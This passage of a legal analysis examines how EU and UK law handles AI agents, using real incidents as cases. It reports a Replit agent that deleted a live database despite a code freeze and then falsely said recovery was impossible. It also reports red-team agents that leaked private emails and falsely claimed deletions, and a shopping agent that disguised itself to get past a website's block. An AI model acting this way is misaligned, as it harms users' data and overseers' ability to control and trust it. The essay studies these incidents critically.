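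| Attack named in Article 15(5) | How prompt injection compares |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning, which manipulates the training data | The injected email arrives after training |
| Model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components | The attacker leaves the model unchanged |
| Adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the model err | The closest match, although the model may understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only about whose instructions count |
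| Confidentiality attacks | Describes the result if private data leaks, but the term often refers to extracting training data |
| Model flaws | Broad enough to include it, but gives a provider little guidance |

Gardhouse and colleagues think the article's general wording is broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation, but that its list is poorly suited to agents. The list focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points, whereas an attacker may lead an agent through a series of individually harmless actions. Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that recent research classifying attacks on agents had come too late for the draft EU standard on AI cybersecurity.

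Still, the list is not exhaustive, so the provider of a high-risk agent could not ignore prompt injection just because the Act does not name it. The larger limitation is that Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. An assistant that books appointments is probably not one, so the GDPR's general duty to keep personal data secure matters more for it.

### Agents that gave email to people who asked

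An attacker may not need hidden text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, using Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. They had email accounts, files, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Each had an owner who configured and controlled it. The team placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, and the agents could edit their own operating instructions.

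The agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One researcher told an agent, Ash, that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. It later returned the text of nine unrelated emails.

In another test, the team planted sensitive details in a fictional owner's mailbox. The agent, Jarvis, refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number in an email. When the non-owner asked for the full email instead, Jarvis disclosed all of it, including the Social Security number, bank account and medical details. In terms of contextual integrity, the non-owner was the wrong recipient both times, but Jarvis's refusal depended on how the request was worded.

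In a third case, Ash reported that it had deleted a secret. It had only reset its local email setup, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A company that relied on a report like this to answer a GDPR erasure request would mislead the person who made the request.

The experiment shows that such disclosures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates, and they invited participants to attack the agents. The software was at an early stage and often malfunctioned, and humans initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents also had broader permissions than a careful company would grant. Some attacks failed, including a prompt injection that a researcher broadcast to the agents. But the people who obtained the emails used only a false story and a few polite requests, which an ordinary fraudster could easily do.

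### What regulators have said

Regulators have mostly responded that existing duties apply and that organizations must work out how to meet them. The ICO's January report was not formal guidance, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. In March 2026 the ICO and the UK's competition, financial and communications regulators agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

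The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents on 8 October. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance." The call covers security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence. Eight concern transparency, and only three concern fairness and purpose limitation.

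Several of the ICO's requests match the difficulties in the dermatologist case. It wants real examples of how organizations judged whether a new purpose was compatible with the original one. It also asks what developers should tell deployers so that they can settle who is controller and who is processor, and how logs can support decisions made in several stages. The questions suggest that the ICO does not yet have settled answers, and it acknowledges that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges". The call created no binding duties, but the evidence will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

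European data protection bodies have issued advice and made some targeted interventions. The EDPB's July guidelines, still a consultation version, cover scraping to train generative AI and do not deal with agents.

*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, tells users to give agents limited rather than open-ended access. This is sensible, but it relies on users to set the limits. The UK's ICO doubts that members of the public know enough to govern agents without help, and puts more responsibility on suppliers.

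Ireland's Data Protection Commission has obtained a more concrete result. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the regulator supervises a number of global technology companies for the whole EU and had been in talks with them about agents. Several had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private message services. AI Policy Log's *Irish DPC* (2026) quotes the regulator's announcement that this training "will not now happen". The regulator did not name the companies.

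### Is the existing law enough?

The Irish result supports the argument that data protection law needs to be applied rather than amended. The GDPR's drafters wanted protection that would not depend on the technology, and training a model on messages that an agent opened to help its user is a new purpose on any reading. The regulator stopped the plans without a new law. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising by the UK regulator, the ICO, likewise concludes that language models and agents create no new set of data protection requirements in that field, though they can change how organizations need to understand and apply the existing ones.

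This argument is convincing for purpose limitation and data minimization. Both rules fit agents, and the law does not have a gap just because a company finds them inconvenient. Impact assessments need a different method, but the GDPR already allows for one.

The argument is less convincing for the sister. She has rights to see and erase her data, but no practical way to learn that an agent has read her email. Stricter enforcement of the duty to inform her could reveal information about the user's own health.

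It is weaker still for people who run an agent themselves. OpenClaw is meant to run on a user's own devices. If the model runs there too, the software's developers may never handle the user's mail. The household exemption may then leave nobody with a controller's duties, even if the agent sends a friend's secrets to a stranger. Lawmakers might accept this, since the GDPR has never governed what people do with letters at home. Otherwise, they would have to amend the exemption.

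## An agent that deletes a database: human oversight

Unlike an agent that only reads a mailbox, a level 2 agent can change or destroy records, and a person who notices a mistake afterwards may be unable to undo it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act relies on human oversight, meaning that someone must be able to follow what the system is doing and intervene. Article 14 sets out what providers must build to allow this, and Article 26 covers the organizations that use the system.

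### The Replit incident

Replit is an online platform whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software businesses called SaaStr, was using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. On 18 July, the ninth day of the project, he posted that the agent had deleted the database.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to his company SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. One directive read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces Lemkin's posts. The agent still ran the database command "npm run db:push" without asking. The deletion removed live records on 1,206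 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It was possible because Replit apps then used one database for both testing and real customer data, which SaaStr had not realized.

When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed the deletion. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked.

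When questioned further, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so this explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed two days later that the agent had deleted production data. He called this "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible".

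Masad announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, let the agent search Replit's internal documentation, and add a planning mode in which the agent could discuss a project without changing it. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

### Article 14, clause by clause

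Article 14 did not apply to this incident, because its requirements take effect in December 2027 at the earliest and a coding agent is not normally high-risk. Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents lists transparency and product cybersecurity rules for coding agents, but not high-risk status. The comparison below is therefore only an illustration, but a high-risk recruitment agent that wiped an employer's applicant records would raise the same questions.

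Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Article 14(3), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds these measures in or identifies ones for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In the Act's terms, Replit would be the provider, SaaStr the deployer and Lemkin the overseer.

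Clause (a) requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. Lemkin didn't know that his test version and the live app shared a database, which a provider bound by clause (a) should have made clear. He also seems to have believed at first that the data was gone. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. That documentation was less useful because the agent contradicted it.

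Clause (b) deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Gardhouse and colleagues leave this clause out when they quote Article 14(4), but it applies well to the false rollback report. An overseer who believed the report would have given up on data that was still there.

Clause (c) requires that the overseer can interpret the output correctly. Users can read a chatbot's output, but the output that mattered here was a command that ran without Lemkin's approval. Even if Replit had shown it to him first, someone building an app without a developer could hardly have known that "db:push", which sounds like an update, would wipe live records.

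Under clause (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Lemkin could disregard what the agent told him about the rollback, but disregarding the deletion would not have restored the data. He could reverse the deletion because Replit had kept earlier versions, although SaaStr says the agent's false report nearly prevented the recovery.

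Clause (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Lemkin's code freeze was an attempt at something similar, but he issued it in the conversation, where it was only more text for the model to consider. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. An effective freeze has to work outside the model, for example by withdrawing the agent's access to the database. Nannini and colleagues list limiting an agent's privileges outside the model among the main compliance challenges for agents.

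The term "safe state" can also cause difficulty. If an agent stops halfway through moving records between two tables, some records may be in neither. A provider would have to design the agent to either complete such a change or undo it.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can always halt or reverse an agent's actions, and they also object to the assumption that anyone can follow those actions in real time. The Replit incident supports the second objection more than the first. Ordinary engineering could have blocked the command and did reverse it, but Lemkin had little chance of seeing what the command would do.

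### Ignoring an answer and undoing an action

Clause (d) lists disregarding an output alongside reversing it, although reversing is far harder. If a chatbot suggests a command that would wipe a database, the user can close the window. Once an agent has run the command, the user needs an intact copy of the data to reverse it, and restoring that copy may lose newer work. For example, if a company backs up its orders at midnight and an agent deletes them at three in the afternoon, the backup lacks the last fifteen hours of orders.

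Gardhouse and colleagues note that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. An incident from April 2026 illustrates this better than Replit's. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a company founder posting as lifeof_jer describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The same request to the hosting provider also deleted all the backups stored at the level of the disk volume. The deletion took nine seconds, so a stop button would have been little use even to someone watching.

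### Do deployers have to carry out the oversight?

Article 14 is addressed to providers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design a system for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They see little in Article 26 that would close this gap:

- Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
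- Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues read this as passive observation, with a duty to suspend use when certain risks arise.
- The general duty to follow the provider's instructions does not, in their view, clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms.

The wording supports only a weaker version of this claim. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text of July 2026, in which this duty remains after that month's amendments. If the instructions require a person to approve every deletion, a deployer that lets the agent delete files without approval is not following them.

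Article 26(3) also implies that the drafters expected deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. As reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, it preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use systems "with competent human oversight".

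Article 26 sets no minimum standard for oversight. It doesn't specify how many agents one person may supervise, how often that person must check on them or how quickly the person must react, so the duty is only as demanding as the provider's instructions. A provider might ask deployers to "monitor the agent appropriately", which almost any arrangement would satisfy, or to review every action, which looks strict but which few people would do carefully for long.

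Stricter duties for deployers would probably not have prevented the deletion of SaaStr's database. Lemkin had the authority to give orders, followed the project closely and repeatedly told the agent to stop making changes. The main failure was in the provider's design, which gave the agent access to live data and offered no way to enforce the freeze.

### How many approvals a day?

Neither article prescribes how a person should supervise an agent. A deployer could require approval for every step or only for irreversible ones, or let the agent work while someone monitors it and can interrupt. These options take very different amounts of people's time.

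Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a working day, grouped into 50 turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, offers a starting point for estimating how many of those actions are irreversible. It reports that 0.8% of nearly a million actions taken by Anthropic's business customers' agents appeared irreversible. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted between 5% and 9% of turns, depending on their experience.

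| Scheme | Demand in a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 1,000 approvals | Nearly 3 hours, at 10 seconds each |
| Approve irreversible steps only | 8 approvals | 16 minutes, at 2 minutes each |
| Monitor with a right to interrupt | No approvals and about 2 to 5 interruptions | As long as the agent runs, if someone really watches |

The number of actions, the number of turns and the time per approval are assumptions, and an agent that manages customer accounts may take far more irreversible actions than one that mostly edits code. But under any similar assumptions, approving every step takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise note that the burden of oversight in general can undermine the main reason for using an agent.

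Having a person approve only the irreversible steps seems like the best compromise, but it depends on the software sorting the steps correctly. If the software mislabels one irreversible action in ten as harmless, about four a week go through without approval in this example. The command in the Replit incident could easily have been mislabeled, because the same command can be harmless on a test database and destructive on a live one. The software would have to consider what a command affects as well as its name.

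Monitoring works best when mistakes develop slowly, as when an agent spends an hour rewriting the wrong part of a program, and is much less useful against an action that takes nine seconds.

### What people do when an agent asks for approval

In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving individual actions to monitoring the work, rather than giving up oversight. It advises lawmakers not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

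The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than this suggests. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these people were trying to get better work out of the agent and may not have been looking for dangerous actions. Anthropic also found that humans were involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. It treats its estimates as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the data, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

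More recent figures make approval of every step look even worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

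A person who approves 1,000 actions a day would pass the fiftieth prompt early in the day. After that, if they performed like the testers, they would miss about 19 of every 20 dangerous commands. People may take more care with their own data than testers do in an artificial environment, but that doesn't easily explain why the testers' performance declined within a session.

People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but the difference still suggests that people would think more carefully about eight well-explained requests a day than about the same eight among a thousand.

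To address this, Anthropic has another AI system check each action. This "auto mode" blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it work for longer, so outside checks would be valuable. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behavior, but he notes that auto mode missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

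Article 14 requires effective oversight by "natural persons", so an automated check cannot satisfy it alone, even if the check catches far more dangerous commands than a person would. A provider could still use such a check as a built-in measure under Article 14(3) and leave the person with fewer decisions. The Act allows this because it requires proportionate measures, and Article 14 does not require approval of every step.

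### Making actions reversible without someone watching

Many engineers would object that the discussion so far relies too much on the person overseeing the agent. If an agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything important, nobody has to catch each mistake in time. Backups let people undo changes, and staged permissions give the agent access to live data only after it has done the work safely elsewhere.

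Replit's current design follows this approach. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can change the test database but can only read a copy of the live one. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags changes to the database's structure that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval before applying the changes to the live database. A user who publishes twice a day has two important approvals to make, however many commands the agent runs. Replit also automatically saves snapshots of the code, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

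The Act leaves room for this approach. Under Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory introduction, oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*). Separating the two databases is such a constraint, but a freeze announced in the conversation is not. Under the same recital, the system should also respond to its human operator, so technical limits reduce the need for human attention without replacing the overseer.

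These measures would have prevented the loss in the Replit incident more reliably than a more attentive user, but they have limits. Backups offer little protection if the agent's credentials can delete them too, as the April 2026 deletion shows, so at least one copy has to be out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. The remaining approvals still require some understanding from the user. If a user renames a column in Replit and doesn't confirm the change as a renaming when publishing, the platform drops the column's data.

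For agents that edit files and databases, it is reasonable to require these technical measures first and save human approval for when changes reach live data. This approach helps less at level 3. An agent can prepare an email in a sandbox, but it has to leave the sandbox to send it, and a backup cannot recall a sent email.

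## An agent that writes to strangers: the duty to disclose AI

An email can't be taken back once it is sent, so it has to include anything the recipient should know about the sender. Suppose a user opening a café in another city tells an agent to "find me a flat to view on Saturday, book dinner for four that evening and get a quote for sixty chairs". The agent emails a landlord, a restaurant and a furniture supplier, none of whom opened a chat window, and signs each message with the user's name. The landlord keeps Saturday afternoon free and a sales representative at the supplier spends an hour on the quote, both believing that a person wrote to them.

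Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has applied to such messages since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The information must be clear and arrive no later than the first interaction. The rule exempts interactions where the AI is obvious and some uses in criminal investigations. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

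California's SB 243 requires notice only to the chatbot's own user. Article 50(1) protects anyone the system interacts with, including third parties such as the landlord, but it requires only that they be told they are dealing with a machine. Someone who receives an agent's email may also need to know whose machine it is, so the article starts to fall short at level 3.

### Which messages does Article 50(1) cover?

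The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how it interprets Article 50. According to the full text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), Article 50(1) applies only if four elements are present:

- **An AI system.** A traditional out-of-office reply does not count.
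- **Intended to interact.** The system must be capable of a two-way exchange. One message and one reply are enough, and either side may start.
- **Directly.** The system itself communicates with the person, without someone else passing on its output.
- **With natural persons.** These include people who act for a company, like the sales representative.

A customer service chatbot on the supplier's website meets all four conditions. Its provider can't argue that customers obviously know it is AI, because the Commission limits that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" and points out that people may mistake a helpdesk chatbot's replies for a human's.

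If the agent only drafts the email to the landlord, and the user reads and sends it, the agent is not interacting directly with the landlord. For the interaction to count as indirect, the Commission requires that the user has properly reviewed the message and is the landlord's main contact. The possibility of human review is not enough, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz also looks at whether a person reviewed and sent the specific output. This is difficult for providers, who must design the system before they know how carefully users will read its drafts. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, and someone who clicks through forty emails in the same way has probably not reviewed them properly.

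An email that the agent sends by itself has all four elements. It should not matter that the landlord only reads it the next morning. The Commission says that direct interaction "typically" happens in real time or nearly so, but it also gives writing and sending messages as an example of direct interaction.

The restaurant might use its own AI agent to answer booking requests. The Commission excludes backend exchanges between AI systems from the disclosure duty if their output is not meant to reach a person, so two agents arranging a booking could be exempt. However, the user's agent cannot tell from an email address who reads the inbox, and if the restaurant's manager reads the message, the agent has written to a person.

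### What the Commission expects of agents

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines applies Article 50(1) to agents that can interact with people while making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts or doing similar tasks. These agents must disclose that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting", whom lawyers call the principal. If a provider cannot reliably tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, as with the restaurant's inbox, it should design the agent to disclose itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

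The Commission wants this default built into the agent's architecture as well as its instructions. A model can overlook an instruction, as Replit's agent did with the code freeze. If the program that sends the emails adds the notice, the model cannot leave it out.

The Commission's example for email is an AI label at the top of the message. Hidden metadata or a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough alone, and neither would a vague word like "assistant". The landlord's email might begin, "This message comes from an AI agent acting for Maria Keller." The provider must design the agent to disclose that it is AI if the landlord writes back to ask whether a person is there.

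The agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization or reports a result. Stephenson Harwood summarizes this as a duty to reaffirm whom the agent acts for, but under paragraph 31 the reminders go to the person giving the instructions, who presumably knows that already. The reminders seem more useful when the agent relies on output from other AI systems, which the Commission specifically mentions. For example, before accepting the quote for the chairs, the user would benefit from knowing that two agents negotiated it and that no person at either company has looked at the price.

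A fraudster can also claim to be an AI agent acting for Maria Keller, so the Commission recommends that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. Its example is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app that stores official electronic credentials. A trusted body could issue a signed statement that a particular agent acts for a particular user and may arrange viewings but not sign a lease. The agent would present the statement with its email, and the landlord's software would check the signature.

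This idea appears in a footnote and is optional. The equivalent for companies, the European Business Wallet, was still a proposal in July. A landlord who reads ordinary email also has no software for checking such a statement. Scholars have proposed agent identifiers for similar reasons.

### What changed between May and July

The label at the top of an email and the wallets were already in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which it published for consultation on 8 May. But the Commission rewrote much of the passage on agents:

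| Issue | May draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those designed to interact with their users and potentially with others | Those capable of interacting with either |
| Provider cannot predict contact with people | Instruct the agent to disclose itself where contact is likely | Also build disclosure into the architecture, where contact is reasonably likely |
| Naming the principal | Not mentioned | The agent must do it |
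| Reminders to the agent's own user | No specific rule for agents | At key steps and every new interaction |
| Someone asks whether it is AI | The Commission encourages providers to ensure disclosure | Providers must ensure disclosure |
| Several agents working together | Not mentioned | Covered if one of them deals directly with people |

The July text is stricter in almost every row. It also closes a loophole by stating that the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty to disclose. The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls the result a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1). The largest addition is the duty to name the principal. It was not in the draft, so nobody could comment on its wording during the consultation.

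### Must an agent say whom it acts for?

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved only the guidelines' content and said they would apply after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page, last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted and offers translations.

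Companies will probably follow the guidelines anyway. Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing about the May draft in Conventus Law (2026), expected that national authorities would follow them closely and would have to justify any departure. But if a provider challenged a fine in court, the authority would have to show that the provider had breached the Act itself.

The default of disclosing AI would probably survive such a challenge. Belitz regards it as a meaningful expansion, from cases where contact with a person is certain to cases where it is plausible. But Article 50(1) is a duty about design, and a provider that can't predict whom its agent will write to has few ways to comply other than making the agent disclose that it is an AI whenever a person might be reading. A provider would have a better argument against the Commission's use of "capable" where the Act says "intended".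 If someone connects an email account to an agent sold only for sorting files, the agent becomes capable of writing to strangers, but its provider never intended this.

The duty to name the principal has a much weaker basis. The Commission justifies it by the need for transparency about a message's origin, the delegation of authority, and accountability for what the agent does. These are good reasons for a rule, but paragraph 31 does not tie them to any words in the Act. Article 50(1) only requires providers to disclose that the other party is an AI system.

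The Commission reads a neighboring provision more literally. Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when a system that recognizes emotions is in operation. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says that this does not include telling them the system's purpose. If that duty doesn't cover the system's purpose, it is hard to see why the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI would cover the name of the user the AI acts for. The FAQ doesn't mention that user at all. Neither does AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), a Slovenian regulator's explanation of Article 50(1), although it covers agents.

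EU lawmakers have also written such a duty elsewhere. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader who telephones a consumer to sell something must say at the start on whose behalf they are calling. The AI Act has no comparable sentence, and lawmakers did not add one when they amended it in July 2026.

The best argument for the Commission relies on the article's purpose, which EU courts take seriously. According to the Act's recitals, disclosure is meant to help people make informed choices and decide how far to trust the system, and the transparency rules as a whole are meant to reduce impersonation and fraud. A landlord who learns only that "an AI system" wants to view the flat can't tell whether the request is genuine or whom to contact if nobody turns up.

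This argument works best where the agent already uses someone's name. If an email has an AI label at the top and "Maria Keller" at the bottom, the landlord may think she wrote it with help from AI. Explaining that an agent wrote it for her is then part of making clear who is interacting with whom. But if the agent writes, "I am an AI agent looking for a flat for a client," the landlord knows everything Article 50(1) mentions. A court might well support an authority over the misleading signature, but it would probably not uphold a fine just for leaving the client's name out of the second email. Courts are usually reluctant to let an authority punish a company for breaking a duty the law does not state.

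### Reasons to withhold a name

Some users have good reasons not to give their name in a first email. A landlord might ignore applicants whose names sound foreign. Someone who has left a violent partner may not want their name in the inboxes of forty landlords in the city they are moving to. The café owner may not want a supplier to learn about the opening, because the supplier also sells to competitors. A human assistant could handle these enquiries by saying they were acting for a client.

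Paragraph 31 has no exception for such cases and leaves open whether a description like "a private tenant" would be enough. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission asks for disclosures that are feasible and proportionate to the context. This could justify disclosing in stages, so that the agent says at once that it is AI and acts for a private tenant, and gives the tenant's name when it arranges a viewing. That would also fit data minimization under the GDPR better than sending a full name to forty people just to ask whether a flat is still available. A wallet might eventually confirm that a real, identified person is behind the agent without revealing who that person is.

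The uncertainty about Article 50(1) also matters under the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for disclosing a user's name. A legal obligation is one possible basis, but non-binding guidelines can't create one. A provider would be safer relying on the user's agreement, which means asking for it before the agent sends the first email.

However, anonymity creates a problem for landlords. An agent can contact five hundred landlords as easily as five, and without names a landlord cannot tell whether ten enquiries come from ten tenants or from one. Disclosing in stages would not solve this, although landlords could refuse to reserve a time for anyone who has not given a name.

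### When the provider does not control the agent

Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider of the system. The company behind the underlying model has this duty only if it also provides the system, although the Commission encourages such companies to help. Deployers have other transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, but not this one. The user in the example is a deployer when ordering chairs for the café and a private person when looking for a flat, but neither role makes the user responsible for the missing label. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) points out that private use does not release the provider from its obligations.

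The provider may not know what to disclose. It can see who opened the account, but that could be a relocation firm that searches for flats for its customers. The principal might then be the firm, the customer or both. A provider could require whoever sets up a task to name the person it is for, but it could seldom check the answer.

Users can also change how an agent behaves. The guidelines require that people are informed throughout the system's lifecycle, whoever uses it, but only for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider". If a provider's program labels every email and a user with access to the code removes the label, the provider has a reasonable defense. A company that modifies an agent and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider and takes over the duty. A private user who edits a few lines on a home computer probably does not become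 a provider, at least judging by the Commission's examples, which concern companies.

Open-source agents such as OpenClaw make this a practical problem. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not extend to Article 50, so whoever provides a complete open-source agent has to build in the disclosure. But someone who publishes only components, such as a tool for sending email, does not have this duty, and anyone can delete the disclosure from their own copy of an open-source agent. The landlord may then receive an unlabelled email even though nobody has broken Article 50(1).

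National market surveillance authorities are mostly responsible for enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible in some cases, including when the same company provides the model and the system. The landlord has the right to complain to an authority, but first has to suspect that an unlabeled email came from an agent. Nothing in the email shows which company built the agent.

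## An agent that shops: website access and binding contracts

If an agent asks for a quote on sixty chairs and then orders them, the supplier will expect payment even though no person placed the order. Courts have more experience with an easier problem, chatbots that give customers wrong information.

### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

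Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to ten dollars more than the total it uses, so Moffatt probably should have received C$660.88.)

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. A business must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and it must compensate a customer who loses money by reasonably relying on a careless statement. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of that website against another.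 Air Canada mentioned a defense in its contract terms but never produced the terms.

The *Moffatt* decision does not bind other courts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That step was easy to take because Moffatt read the chatbot's answer, believed it and bought the tickets.

Suppose Moffatt's own agent had questioned the chatbot and booked the flights. Moffatt might never have seen the answer. A court could still find reliance, much as a company relies on what its employees read. But the failure to check the linked page would be harder to excuse, since software can read a page in a second. The tribunal's reasoning therefore becomes less certain at level 4, where the agent makes the purchase.

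### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

The leading case on shopping agents concerns access to a retailer's website. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for a product and buy it.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October 2025, gives the company's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent working inside customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

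Amazon sued four days after the letter. It relied on two laws against unauthorized computer access:

- The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or beyond what they are authorized to do, and obtains information. Victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000 within a year.
- California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it.

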